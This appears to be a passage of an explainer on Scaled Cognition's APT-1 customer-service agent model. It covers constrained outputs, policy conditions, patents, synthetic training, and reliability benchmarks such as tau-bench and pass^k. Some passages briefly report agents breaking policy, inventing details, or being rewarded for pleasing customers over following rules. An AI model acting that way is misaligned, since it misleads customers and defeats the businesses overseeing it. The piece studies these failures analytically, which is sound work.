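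Tracking is harder to apply to a neural network because, in a transformer, any token of the reply can depend on any of the text before it. Once the fraud team's note is part of the input, nobody can tell from the reply alone whether the note influenced it. Strict tracking therefore probably happens outside the network, in software that moves the values on the model's instructions. That software could also keep the note away from whichever part of the system writes the reply. Klein did not say how APT does the tracking.

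He did mention one benefit, that the model leaves a trail for auditors as it works. An ordinary model asked to explain a decision will write a plausible explanation, but the explanation may not match the computation that led to the decision. A log of the records the agent read and the policy it applied would be much more useful to a bank's regulator.

Scaled Cognition says on its homepage that two controls, "Copy Types" and "Function Conditions", keep agents within policy and eliminate hallucinations, but it does not define either term. In programming, a type specifies what kind of value something is, such as a date or an amount of money. A Copy Type is therefore probably a kind of value that the agent can only copy from a source, such as a bank record or the customer's message, and never make up.

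This reading fits SiliconANGLE's description of APT, which says that it retrieves existing records rather than generating new data in response to requests. APT also writes sentences, so the description makes sense only for the facts within them. For example, the model could write "I can see a charge of [amount] from [merchant]", along with a pointer to the right record, and ordinary software would fill in the brackets. The model would never write the digits of $84.20, so it could not turn them into $82.40. Roth told Rosenbush that an agent handling a prescription refill must get every digit of the prescription number right, and copying would protect that number in the same way.

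Limiting the model to the listed records can still lead to an error if the right record is missing. Suppose the hotel charge is on the customer's other card, and the account the agent is looking at shows only the groceries and a $19.99 subscription. The model may give these probabilities of 2% and 1%. If the software allows nothing else, renormalising raises them to 67% and 33%, and the agent disputes a charge the customer never mentioned. A sensible designer would include a "no matching charge" option so that the agent could ask her about it.

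Copying also works only for facts that are already recorded in the right form. If the customer asks how many days she has left to dispute the charge, no record holds the answer, so a program has to calculate it. If she asks why she doesn't qualify for the temporary credit, the agent can quote the policy word for word, which is safe but may be hard to understand. It can instead put the policy in simpler words, but that brings back the risk of changing its meaning.

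### Conditions on actions

A Function Condition is most likely a test that must pass before the agent can use a particular function. For the temporary credit, the condition would be that the charge is no more than $50. Since the charge is $84.20, the software would refuse the call, or would remove the function from the list of actions the model can choose. It would do this every time, however well the customer argued.

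The partners' descriptions agree with this reading. *APT-1 (Agentic Pretrained Transformer)*, a page by the AI model host Baseten, says that APT-1 enforces policies through "architectural constraints rather than prompting". According to a listing in AI Agents Directory, the constraints apply when the agent calls a function. Both descriptions probably repeat Scaled Cognition's own claims, so they help to show what the company means but do not confirm that the controls work.

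Stopping the agent from crediting an account does not by itself stop it from telling the customer that the money is on its way. The software would also have to tie the agent's statements to its actions, for instance by letting it mention a credit only if the system had issued one. The 2022 paper's grammar of acceptable replies would do this, but the company has not said whether APT has anything similar.

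According to the homepage, businesses can set rules in natural language, so something has to translate a rule such as "no temporary credit above $50" into a condition that a computer can test. Trea lists an application by the company for generating an agent's instructions from training materials, which suggests that the company wants to automate at least part of this work. A model could make a mistake in the translation, but a person can check a written condition once, before any customer relies on it, which is much easier than checking thousands of conversations afterwards.

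Some rules are hard to translate into software. Checking the 60-day limit only requires subtracting one date from another. But if the policy also allowed a credit in "cases of clear fraud", a person or model would have to judge whether the customer's case was clear. The software could then enforce that judgement perfectly, but the result would be no more reliable than the person or model that made the judgement.

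### Waiting for the result

The remaining mistake in the example was telling the customer that the dispute was open when it was not. According to the company's homepage, its agents verify outcomes before confirming them to the user. Baseten and SiliconANGLE describe the same step.

When a customer asks to open a dispute, a confirmation with a case number is the plausible reply, whether or not the bank's system responded. If the agent can only copy the case number from the dispute system's response, it has no number to give when the system doesn't respond.

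The company does not say how thorough the check is. The simplest check would wait for the dispute system to report success, while a stricter one would reread the account to look for the new dispute. The difference matters most when no reply arrives, because the request may still have gone through. An agent that just tried again might open a second dispute over the same $84.20, whereas one that reread the account first would find the existing dispute.

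Engineers can also build this step into an ordinary agent, and many do. APT's advantage, if it has one, is that the developer cannot forget to include the step and the model cannot skip it.

### What the patent applications describe

Two of the company's patent applications are about controlling agents. Companies often file for patents on ideas they never sell, so the applications are better evidence of what the founders were thinking than of what is in APT.

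Scaled Cognition filed "Automated agent controls" in December 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Automated Agent Controls* reproduces a letter of 19 March 2026 from the patent examiner, which restates the main claims. They describe the following procedure:

1. The software generates a declarative specification, which states what has to be true of the agent's behaviour without saying how to achieve it. It contains a general policy and a specific one.
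2. The agent talks to a customer under these rules.
3. A machine-learning system examines the conversation and determines whether the agent followed the rules.
4. If the agent broke the rule for an item on a checklist, the software sends the relevant part of the conversation to a large language model, together with the rule, and asks for a response that satisfies it.

In the bank's case, the agent might promise the customer a temporary credit. The checker would find that this breaks the $50 rule. A language model would then receive the passage and the rule and write a reply without the promise. The restated claims do not specify whether this happens before the customer sees the original reply.

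This is a model checking another model's work, which Klein argued against on the podcast. It also looks much like something "bolted on after the fact", the phrase he used in the June announcement to describe what his company does not do. The application predates the first trademark filing for APT by nearly ten months, so it may describe a design that the company has since replaced. But the homepage also advertises guardrails that monitor conversations in real time and block any policy violations. The product most likely combines built-in limits with checks of this kind, which would be sensible engineering, though a less pure approach than the marketing suggests.

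The examiner rejected the application mainly because, in the examiner's view, it claims an abstract idea, managing how an agent deals with customers, carried out on ordinary computers. The examiner did not rule on whether the method works, but withdrew an earlier objection and accepted that the combination of steps would not have been obvious from previous inventions. In the US, an applicant can appeal even a "final" rejection or ask for further examination, and the site still listed the application as pending in late May 2026.

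Trea lists the other application, "State machine driven automated agent with nested auditing", as US 20250156703, published on 15 May 2025 with Klein's name on it. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only along permitted routes. For a disputed charge, the states might be identifying the customer, finding the charge, checking the rules, filing the dispute and confirming it. An agent that had not identified the customer could not move on to filing, whatever the customer wrote. "Nested auditing" suggests checks within checks, perhaps one on each step and another on the whole conversation. The title does not specify whether fixed rules or another model would do the auditing, and fixed rules would give a much stronger guarantee.

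In October 2024, six days after it applied for the APT trademark, the company also filed an application titled "Rapid interactive iteration for prompt design". The company was evidently still writing prompts, at least while developing its products, even though Klein dismisses the usual way of controlling agents as "prompt and pray".

### Sharing the work with other models

The routing that Khosla described to Rosenbush chooses a model for each part of a query based on factors such as how much reliability that part needs. According to the homepage, customers can use APT-1 alone or with open-source models and models from other labs.

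Suppose the bank's customer asks for her money back and also wants to know how thieves usually get card numbers. APT could look up the charge and file the dispute, and a general model could answer the question about thieves, since the bank has no record to copy for that answer. This division is reasonable because a general model can give a much fuller answer about card fraud, and a slight error in it would harm the bank less than a false statement about the customer's account.

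The system's reliability also depends on the component that decides which model gets each part of the message. If it sends the question about the temporary credit to the general model, APT's conditions never apply. Joining the answers can also introduce errors. A general model that rewrote both answers as one paragraph could change $84.20 to $82.40 after APT had copied it correctly. Neither Khosla nor the company has said what does the routing, how often it makes mistakes or whether another model can edit APT's output.

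Klein's objection to having models check each other only partly applies here, because the models do different jobs and most replies would need only one of them. But customers deal with the bank's whole agent, and the claim that APT does not hallucinate covers only part of it.

### Why the domain has to be narrow

Each of these controls needs material that someone has prepared in advance. Constrained decoding needs a list of valid calls, copying needs records to copy from, and conditions need rules that a program can test. A bank can supply all of this for card disputes because it already has the database, the software functions and a written policy. The 2020 dataflow system had the same requirement, and its conversations were limited to calendars, places, people and the weather.

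Nobody could draw up such lists for everything that people ask a general chatbot. If the customer asked whether to call the hotel before disputing the charge, no record would contain the answer. The software would have to either let the model write freely, as an ordinary language model does, or prevent it from answering. Roth acknowledged this limit when he told Rosenbush that the company's techniques work only in narrow domains.

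## How is the model trained, and how is an agent tested before customers use it?

Scaled Cognition trains APT on invented conversations in which software simulates both the customers and the computer systems of the companies they contact. Businesses that buy the model test their own agents in a similar way. Scaled Cognition has described its method only in outline.

### Why the company made its own data

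The web has plenty of text about customer service, but a public complaint thread shows only what the customer and the employee wrote, not the rule the employee was following, the records on her screen or the buttons she clicked. Klein said on Chain of Thought that his team needed data connecting all of these with what the customer wanted. No such data existed, so the team had to make it.

Call centres have some of this information, but it is private and full of personal details. Paying people to act out conversations is slow. The founders' 2020 system at Microsoft needed tens of thousands of conversations to cover a few everyday topics, and every new bank or airline would have its own rules and software. Baseten describes APT-1's training data as fully synthetic, meaning software generated all of it, and each conversation is paired with the actions that should follow.

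### Simulated customers with a rule to test

The company's December 2023 patent application, "Generating training data from scenario driven simulated users", describes one way to make such data. Trea lists it as US 20250182128, and Prosecution Insights reproduces a letter from the patent examiner that restates the claims.

Take an invented online shop whose agent may change a delivery address only until the parcel ships. The application calls a rule like this a "control". The procedure would then go roughly as follows:

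1. A large language model receives the control, the agent's role and a request for scenarios that test the rule. In one scenario, a customer has just moved house and her parcel left the warehouse an hour ago.
2. The software creates a simulated user from the scenario, who asks the agent to send the parcel to her new home.
3. The agent replies and acts, and the software takes an excerpt of the conversation that includes one of the agent's actions.
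4. An evaluator, which may be another language model, checks whether the action followed the control.
5. If it did, the excerpt goes into a "validated pool" of training data.

Scenarios written around a rule give the model much more practice with awkward cases than ordinary transcripts would, since most real customers ask for things that the policy allows. But the evaluator can make mistakes, and if it approves a late change of address, the model will learn to make late changes. Klein told Bronsdon that his team built its tools for finding hallucinations mostly because it needed clean data, and that getting the data right took a long time.

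The examiner rejected all 20 claims in May 2025, partly because earlier patents already described training a chatbot on simulated conversations and choosing examples by how well the agent had behaved. According to Prosecution Insights, this examiner had granted only one of 67 applications, so the rejection is weak evidence about the invention. But the earlier patents show that the basic idea is older than the company, and IEEE Spectrum reports that AI labs are investing billions in simulated environments where models learn by trial and error. Any advantage Scaled Cognition has probably comes from how good its simulations are.

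### Why conversations are harder than chess

Baseten says the company then refines the model through agent-to-agent self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Klein said this works so well for chess and Go because one player wins even if both move at random, so the program always has something to learn from. The rules also define the legal moves, and nobody can dispute the result. Mathematics is the next easiest case, because a proof checker can confirm a solution. For code, software can run the program and check whether it passes its tests.

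A service conversation has no winner. The customer leaves happier when the shop's agent breaks the rule and changes the address than when it correctly refuses, so rewarding the agent for satisfied customers would recreate the problem of Klein's imaginary delivery company.

Klein's answer was to simulate the whole situation: the user, the agent, the APIs, the policies and everybody's goals. A program can then check at least part of the result, such as whether the address in the shop's order record has changed. Suppose the agent goes through the moving-house scenario eight times, leaving the address alone six times and wrongly changing it twice. If a correct run scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.75. One common form of reinforcement learning compares each run's score with that average. It strengthens the choices made in each correct run in proportion to 0.25 and weakens those in each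 wrong run in proportion to 0.75. If all eight runs had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing, so the designers need scenarios that the agent sometimes gets wrong.

The order record cannot show whether the agent explained the refusal clearly or gave the true reason. A person or another model has to judge that, and the company has not disclosed how it scores these explanations.

Self-play in customer service also differs from self-play in chess because a customer and an agent mostly cooperate. When a chess program plays against itself, each improvement also makes its opponent stronger. Two models trained to complete a service conversation together could instead learn an easy routine in which, for example, the customer always has her order number ready. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its simulated customers difficult on purpose.

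### Weighting mistakes by their consequences

A loss function is a formula that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss function for language models adds up −ln(p) over all the tokens in an example, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It weights every token equally, so the choice between "Certainly" and "Of course" counts as much as the choice between cancelling an order and redirecting a parcel.

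APT's training uses "non-standard loss functions", according to Weights & Biases, which account for the importance and consequences of actions instead of the exact prediction of tokens. The simplest way to do this would be to give each token a weight, w:

loss = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ).

In this invented example, two models learn from a reply made up of nine ordinary words and one token that selects the action.

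| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct word | 90% | 80% |
| Probability of the correct action | 50% | 90% |
| Ordinary loss | 1.64 | 2.11 |
| Loss with the action weighted 10 times | 7.88 | 3.06 |

Model B has the lower weighted loss, while Model A has the lower ordinary loss because it predicts the wording better, even though it gets the action right only half the time.

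This version still treats all wrong actions alike. Another would assign a penalty to each. Suppose the right action is to redirect the parcel, and the penalty is 1 point for asking for the order number again and 50 points for cancelling the order. A model that redirects 90% of the time, asks again 5% of the time and cancels 5% of the time has an average penalty of 2.55 points. A model that redirects 80% of the time and otherwise asks again is right less often, but its average penalty is only 0.2 points because it never cancels the order.

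Weights & Biases gives no formula. Either version would fit its description, and both require someone to choose the numbers. If cancelling carries a very large penalty, the model may learn to ask one more question whenever it is unsure, which will annoy customers who do want to cancel.

### An open method from Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has published a similar method in full, along with 5,000 of the resulting conversations. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which addresses the same shortage of data. The paper attributes the frequent failure of generating a whole conversation at once to the fact that each turn depends on the results of earlier calls, so one error can ruin the rest. The software therefore determines the correct actions first and generates the conversation afterwards.

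They used a simulated shop and airline from τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents. These came with written policies and 28 API functions, of which 15 only read data and 13 change it. The software picked a plausible sequence of functions, added some records, rules and a description of a customer, and asked a language model to write a task. Each task consisted of the customer's request, the correct actions and the information the agent should give the customer.

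Every task then had to pass several checks. The software ran the actions in the simulated system to see whether they worked, along with tests the team had written from the policies. A committee of language models voted on whether the actions did what the customer had asked. If a task failed, the model that wrote it received an explanation and tried again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. This feedback raised the share of tasks that passed from 28% to 70%. The software also joined simple tasks into longer ones and checked for conflicts, such as a customer returning and canceling the same order.

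In the second phase, one language model played the customer, revealing the request gradually, while GPT-4o played the agent. The customer model tended to drift from its instructions or follow the agent's lead, so it drafted four replies at each turn and chose the best. The researchers kept a conversation only if the agent made the right changes to the records and gave the customer the right information. 67% of tasks succeeded within three attempts. The average conversation had six customer turns and seven API calls.

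Prabhakar and colleagues then trained open models from Meta and Alibaba, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to imitate the agent's side of these conversations. They also added other data on using APIs. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of two OpenAI models of the time. Its last two columns come from BFCL, a test of how well models call functions.

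| Model | τ-bench tasks completed | BFCL, several turns | BFCL, no suitable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 70 billion | 56.2 | 75.1 | 78.7 |
| Salesforce, 32 billion | 54.6 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Salesforce, 8 billion | 46.7 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| Salesforce, 3 billion | 38.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| Salesforce, 1 billion | 21.8 | 43.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 47.6 | 83.8 |
| o1 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 87.8 |

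The largest model started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which completed only 38.2% of the τ-bench tasks without the extra training. Even the smallest model beat o1 on BFCL's longer conversations. But the smaller models did badly when the right response was to call no function, and the 3-billion-parameter model got only 58% of those cases right. Training on successful actions may make a small model more likely to act when it shouldn't, which is a serious flaw in an agent that handles money.

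These results make some of Scaled Cognition's claims more believable, including the low reported cost of APT-1. Synthetic conversations can turn a fairly small model into a competitive agent, and the training itself can be cheap. Salesforce trained its agents on a single server, though it started from models that other companies had already paid to train.

However, the τ-bench scores may overstate how well the method works, because the training data used the same functions and policies as the test. A company that generates new data for each client could get the same benefit, but one that sells a single model to many clients might not. Salesforce also discarded every conversation in which GPT-4o failed, so its models saw no examples of the tasks that GPT-4o could not do. It used ordinary imitation and left reinforcement learning for future work, so the experiment provides no evidence about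 self-play or consequence-weighted losses, the parts of APT's training that Scaled Cognition presents as new.

### Testing a customer's agent

A business can't let an untested agent issue real refunds, so Scaled Cognition supplies GenAPI, a simulation tool that, according to SiliconANGLE, replicates a client's APIs and tests how reliably APT works with them. The shop could use it to check what the agent does when the order system returns an error or doesn't respond. On its homepage, Scaled Cognition also offers scenario tests with simulated customers and a scorecard for accuracy, policy adherence and the share of problems resolved.

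The name GenAPI suggests that a generative model produces the simulated systems' replies. If so, those replies could be plausible but wrong. A simulated order system might accept a date format that the real one rejects, and the agent would then pass the test but fail in real use. API Evangelist, a site that profiles software interfaces, found no public developer documentation in August 2026, so only the company and its clients can see how closely the simulation matches the real systems.

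Another tool, AgentTwin, drafts an agent from past conversations and data about the client's best existing agents. This could save a lot of time, because staff often know things no manual contains, but it could also copy bad habits. If the shop's employees regularly ignored the address rule to calm angry customers, the agent might treat the exception as policy, so somebody should compare the draft with the written rules. A team could use the version control and testing tools that SiliconANGLE mentions to rerun its old scenarios after every change.

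Once the agent is live, the software monitors its conversations for policy violations and tracks outcomes and customers' mood. Only this stage involves real customers, but some of them may receive a wrong answer before monitoring catches it. Monitoring will also miss many of the plausible errors that worry Klein most.

### Simulated customers are too easy

Both the training and the tests depend on simulated customers behaving like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between human and simulated customers by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. All of them dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

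The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. The simulated customers wrote more, gave all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with about 15% of people's.

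More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructing one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some of its habits but made it less like them overall. Stanford's HumanLM project, which trained models to imitate users, found that real people's replies varied far more than synthetic ones. Its paper *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* warns that progress on synthetic data may not carry over to real users.

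The automatic score also predicted people's judgments poorly. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistake, since a person who gets a forbidden refund will probably call the conversation a success. But τ-bench also contains known errors, and a company that uses a similar score as a reward will train its model on the score's errors.

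*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. On shop tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. But on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39% of the time with them. Chance could explain part of these differences, because five attempts give only a rough estimate and each level of difficulty had just three tasks.

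More worryingly, they found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated users were also a less accurate guide to the results for Black participants, so a bank that tested its agent only in simulation could easily miss this gap.

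APT's built-in limits should reduce the damage, since they apply to rude and polite customers alike. The gap matters more when the model has to work out what the customer wants, which still depends on prediction. An impatient customer who types "wrong house, fix it" may have given the agent too little information, and a model trained on clear, complete requests may guess the rest.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Scaled Cognition's clients have thousands of real conversations that could make its simulated customers more lifelike. But the company promises on its homepage that its system retains no data and that personal data never leaves the client's business, so it would need clients' permission to learn from those conversations.

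## How is an agent's reliability measured, and what do the company's figures show?

A bank wants to know whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time, which an average success rate doesn't show. Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, built τ-bench partly to measure this consistency. The benchmark also supplied the simulated shop and airline for Salesforce's training data.

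### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent at two fictional businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a policy document and a set of functions for reading and changing the records. It has 115 tasks at the shop and 50 at the airline.

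A language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The model's instructions also describe her as sad, in debt and "very brief". The agent can't see these instructions and has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

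The designers wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state. In Mei's case, the only change should be the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The wording of the replies doesn't otherwise affect the result, and there is no partial credit.

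This method is fast and objective, but it misses some errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, and still pass. The software also checks only for the required figures, so the agent could invent a delivery date without losing the point. Even a perfect score on τ-bench would therefore not prove that an agent never hallucinates.

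The benchmark does detect invented IDs that reach the database. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, the best model, made an average of 0.46 calls per shop task using a nonexistent customer, product, order or item ID, and GPT-3.5 made 2.08. If Scaled Cognition's Copy Types work as their name suggests, they should prevent such calls. But over half of the 36 GPT-4o failures the researchers read through involved a wrong value in a call or wrong information for the customer, and many of these were reasoning errors. For example, when a customer wanted a less bright lamp, the agent chose the wrong one from the catalogue. That lamp has a real ID, so copying would not have prevented the error. In another quarter of the failures, the agent made a wrong decision about the rules, and in the rest it completed only part of the request.

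Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the policy document. Its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. Common sense is enough for most of the shop's tasks, so the airline is the better test of whether an agent follows rules.

### Repeating the same task

The same paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

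pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeeded in three of them, so the estimate is 50%. Simply squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, and with so few attempts that shortcut overstates the result on average. The formula needs at least k attempts at each task, so measuring pass^50 takes at least 50.

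(Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code, where software can pick out the version that works, but a customer with a cancelled flight gets only one attempt.)

Comparing two hypothetical agents shows how much repetition matters. An erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a steady agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest.

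| Attempts that must all succeed (k) | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 70% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 70% |

This is why Klein would choose the steady agent. But that agent is better only if the company knows which 70% of tasks it can do and sends the rest to staff. If the company sent every customer to an agent, the erratic one would help 90 in 100 and the steady one only 70.

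Real agents fall between the two. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612^8), so it must have been solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

### Faulty tasks and faulty customers

Errors in the test also lower an agent's score, and τ-bench has many. *Benchmark*, Princeton University's page on a cleaned version of the airline tasks, describes the main faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that correctly refuses will fail. Some tasks are ambiguous, and some refer to dates that have passed, which makes the requested action impossible.

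Known problems affect 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and the cleaned version keeps the other 26. Among the 13 agents on each leaderboard, the best accuracy was 58.8% on the full set, according to its own page, *Benchmark*, and 83.1% on the cleaned one. A very high score on the original tasks is therefore hard to interpret. For instance, AUI's *We raised $20M at a $750M valuation* gives a preliminary score of 90.8–92.5% for the company's Apollo-1 agent. On the original set, that score would mean passing at least 19 of the 24 faulty tasks.

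Test tasks can also leak. In December 2025 Princeton withdrew the results of one type of agent from its older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because that agent's file of worked examples included tasks from the test.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which Sierra's researchers released the year after the original, added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work, such as turning off airplane mode. The simulated customer has a simulated phone with its own functions. Software combines small faults into 2,285 possible tasks, of which the researchers used 114. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the phone itself instead of guiding the customer.

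Barres and colleagues also had people check the simulated customers for mistakes, such as asking for something that contradicted their instructions. The customers made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone company conversations. The mistake was bad enough to prevent the agent from completing the task in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone company conversations.

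These mistakes can greatly lower pass^k. If the simulated customer ruins 13% of airline conversations at random, even a perfect agent has a pass^50 of only about 0.1% (0.87^50). At the phone company, its pass^50 would be about 4.5%. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the mistakes are likely to cluster in certain tasks and newer models may play the customer better. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer and noted that the latest release of τ²-bench fixes more than 75 airline and shop tasks. Still, a pass^50 score may depend as much on the simulated customer as on the agent.

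### First place, and 114% higher accuracy

Scaled Cognition claimed first place on "agentic benchmarks" in the older post that Mike Gold reproduces, but it named no test, score or rival. If τ-bench was one of the tests, the rival models of the time were weak by today's standards. The best airline score in the 2024 paper was 35.2%, and the best on Princeton's older leaderboard, which includes models released up to August 2025, was 56%. First place in that period would have been an achievement for a start-up, but it would be weak evidence of how APT compares with the models of late 2026.

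The newer claim, from the customer story by Weights & Biases, is that APT-1's accuracy at pass^50 is 114% higher than that of the best general-purpose model.

"114% higher" means 2.14 times as high. APT-1 cannot score above 100%, so the rival scored at most 100/2.14, or 46.7%. Both scores could be much lower. The ratio would be the same if APT-1 scored 60% and the rival 28%, or if they scored 10% and 4.7%, which would be too low for a bank to use either system.

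APT-1 probably scored below 100%. According to the story, performance "stays at 100%" for the kinds of error the company guarantees against, which suggests it declines with repetition for other kinds.

The figure is also little guide to how often the two models succeed in a single attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, a ratio of 2.14 after 50 attempts would correspond to only 1.015 for one attempt, because 1.015^50 is about 2.1. APT-1 might then succeed 95.5% of the time and its rival 94.1%. At the other extreme, if each model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, APT-1 would solve more than twice as many. The actual single-attempt ratio is probably somewhere in between, but the story doesn't include the scores needed to narrow it down.

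It also leaves out the absolute scores at pass^50, the name of the rival model and its settings, the test set, the number of tasks and attempts, and the margin of error. The test set may matter most, because if the company used its own simulated businesses, APT-1 may have trained on similar ones, which would have put the general model at a disadvantage. The τ-bench scores may overstate the performance of Salesforce's models in a similar way.

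Running such a test on public tasks would not cost much, but an outsider would need access to APT. Barres and colleagues paid about $40 to run GPT-4.1 once through every task in all three τ²-bench domains, so 50 runs would cost about $2,000 at those prices.

### The Princeton study of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton directly measured the consistency of 15 general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on the 26 cleaned airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web and work with files. They did not test APT.

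The researchers borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the customer words the request differently, a function fails or the data arrives in another format.
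- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, such as refunding too much money, and how serious the harm is.

Twelve separate metrics cover these dimensions. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare but disastrous failures.

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task, it takes the share of successful attempts, p, and calculates (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent described earlier would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. (Readers found a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated this metric, so some older figures from the study differ.)

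Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability, though the gains were larger in customer service than on GAIA. The table's figures for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* come from the study's online dashboard. The paper describes five attempts per task, but the dashboard's percentages for these models fit three, so the last two columns assume three.

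| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Same result every time | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 tasks | 1 to 3 tasks |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 tasks | 12 or 13 tasks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |

Outcome consistency barely rose, mainly because Claude 3 Haiku already failed consistently. The number of tasks an airline could safely hand over rose from at most three to at least 18. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, which is useful for research. But pass^k is a better guide for a company deciding how much work to give an agent, and by that measure general models have become much more reliable.

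AI agents are still not reliable enough for many businesses. Given the same request each time, GPT-5.5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed on five of the 26 tasks. It also broke a rule in about 6% of conversations, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. These rates are approximate because GPT-4o judged the violations. The most common violation across all 15 models was getting an amount of money wrong. APT's controls should help with this when the right amount is already in a record.

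The study partly supports a remark by Scaled Cognition's Anthony Platanios in the Weights & Biases story that general models always vary somewhat, "even at temperature zero". Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied between attempts, which they attribute to tiny rounding differences and server load. APT presumably runs on similar hardware, so it should vary in the same way wherever the network makes the choice and no rule limits it.

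A company also can't count on the agent to identify the tasks it will fail. After each task, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. When comparing a random success with a random failure, they would find that GPT-5.5 was more confident about the success 72% of the time, and GPT-5.2 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These results give some support to Klein's complaint that models don't know what they know, although the newer model did noticeably better.

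Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. This is encouraging for Scaled Cognition, whose model is smaller than the leading ones. But some of the smaller models' consistency may be repeated failure at the same tasks, as with Claude 3 Haiku.

### General models in late 2026

Recent scores on τ²-bench's airline tasks suggest that the test can no longer separate the best models. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the *τ²-Bench* leaderboard at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, with a score of 80.0%. GPT-5.1 came out in 2025, and OpenAI has since released several much more capable models.

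The top scores are also close together on Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which appears to be a copy of OpenRouter's from August. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.9% at a cost of $0.92 per task, while Ling 3.1 Flash scored 79.3% at about $0.03. Such different models all stop just short of 80%, more likely because of remaining faults in the tasks and the simulated customers than because of a limit the models share. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host each model, not to rank the models' abilities.

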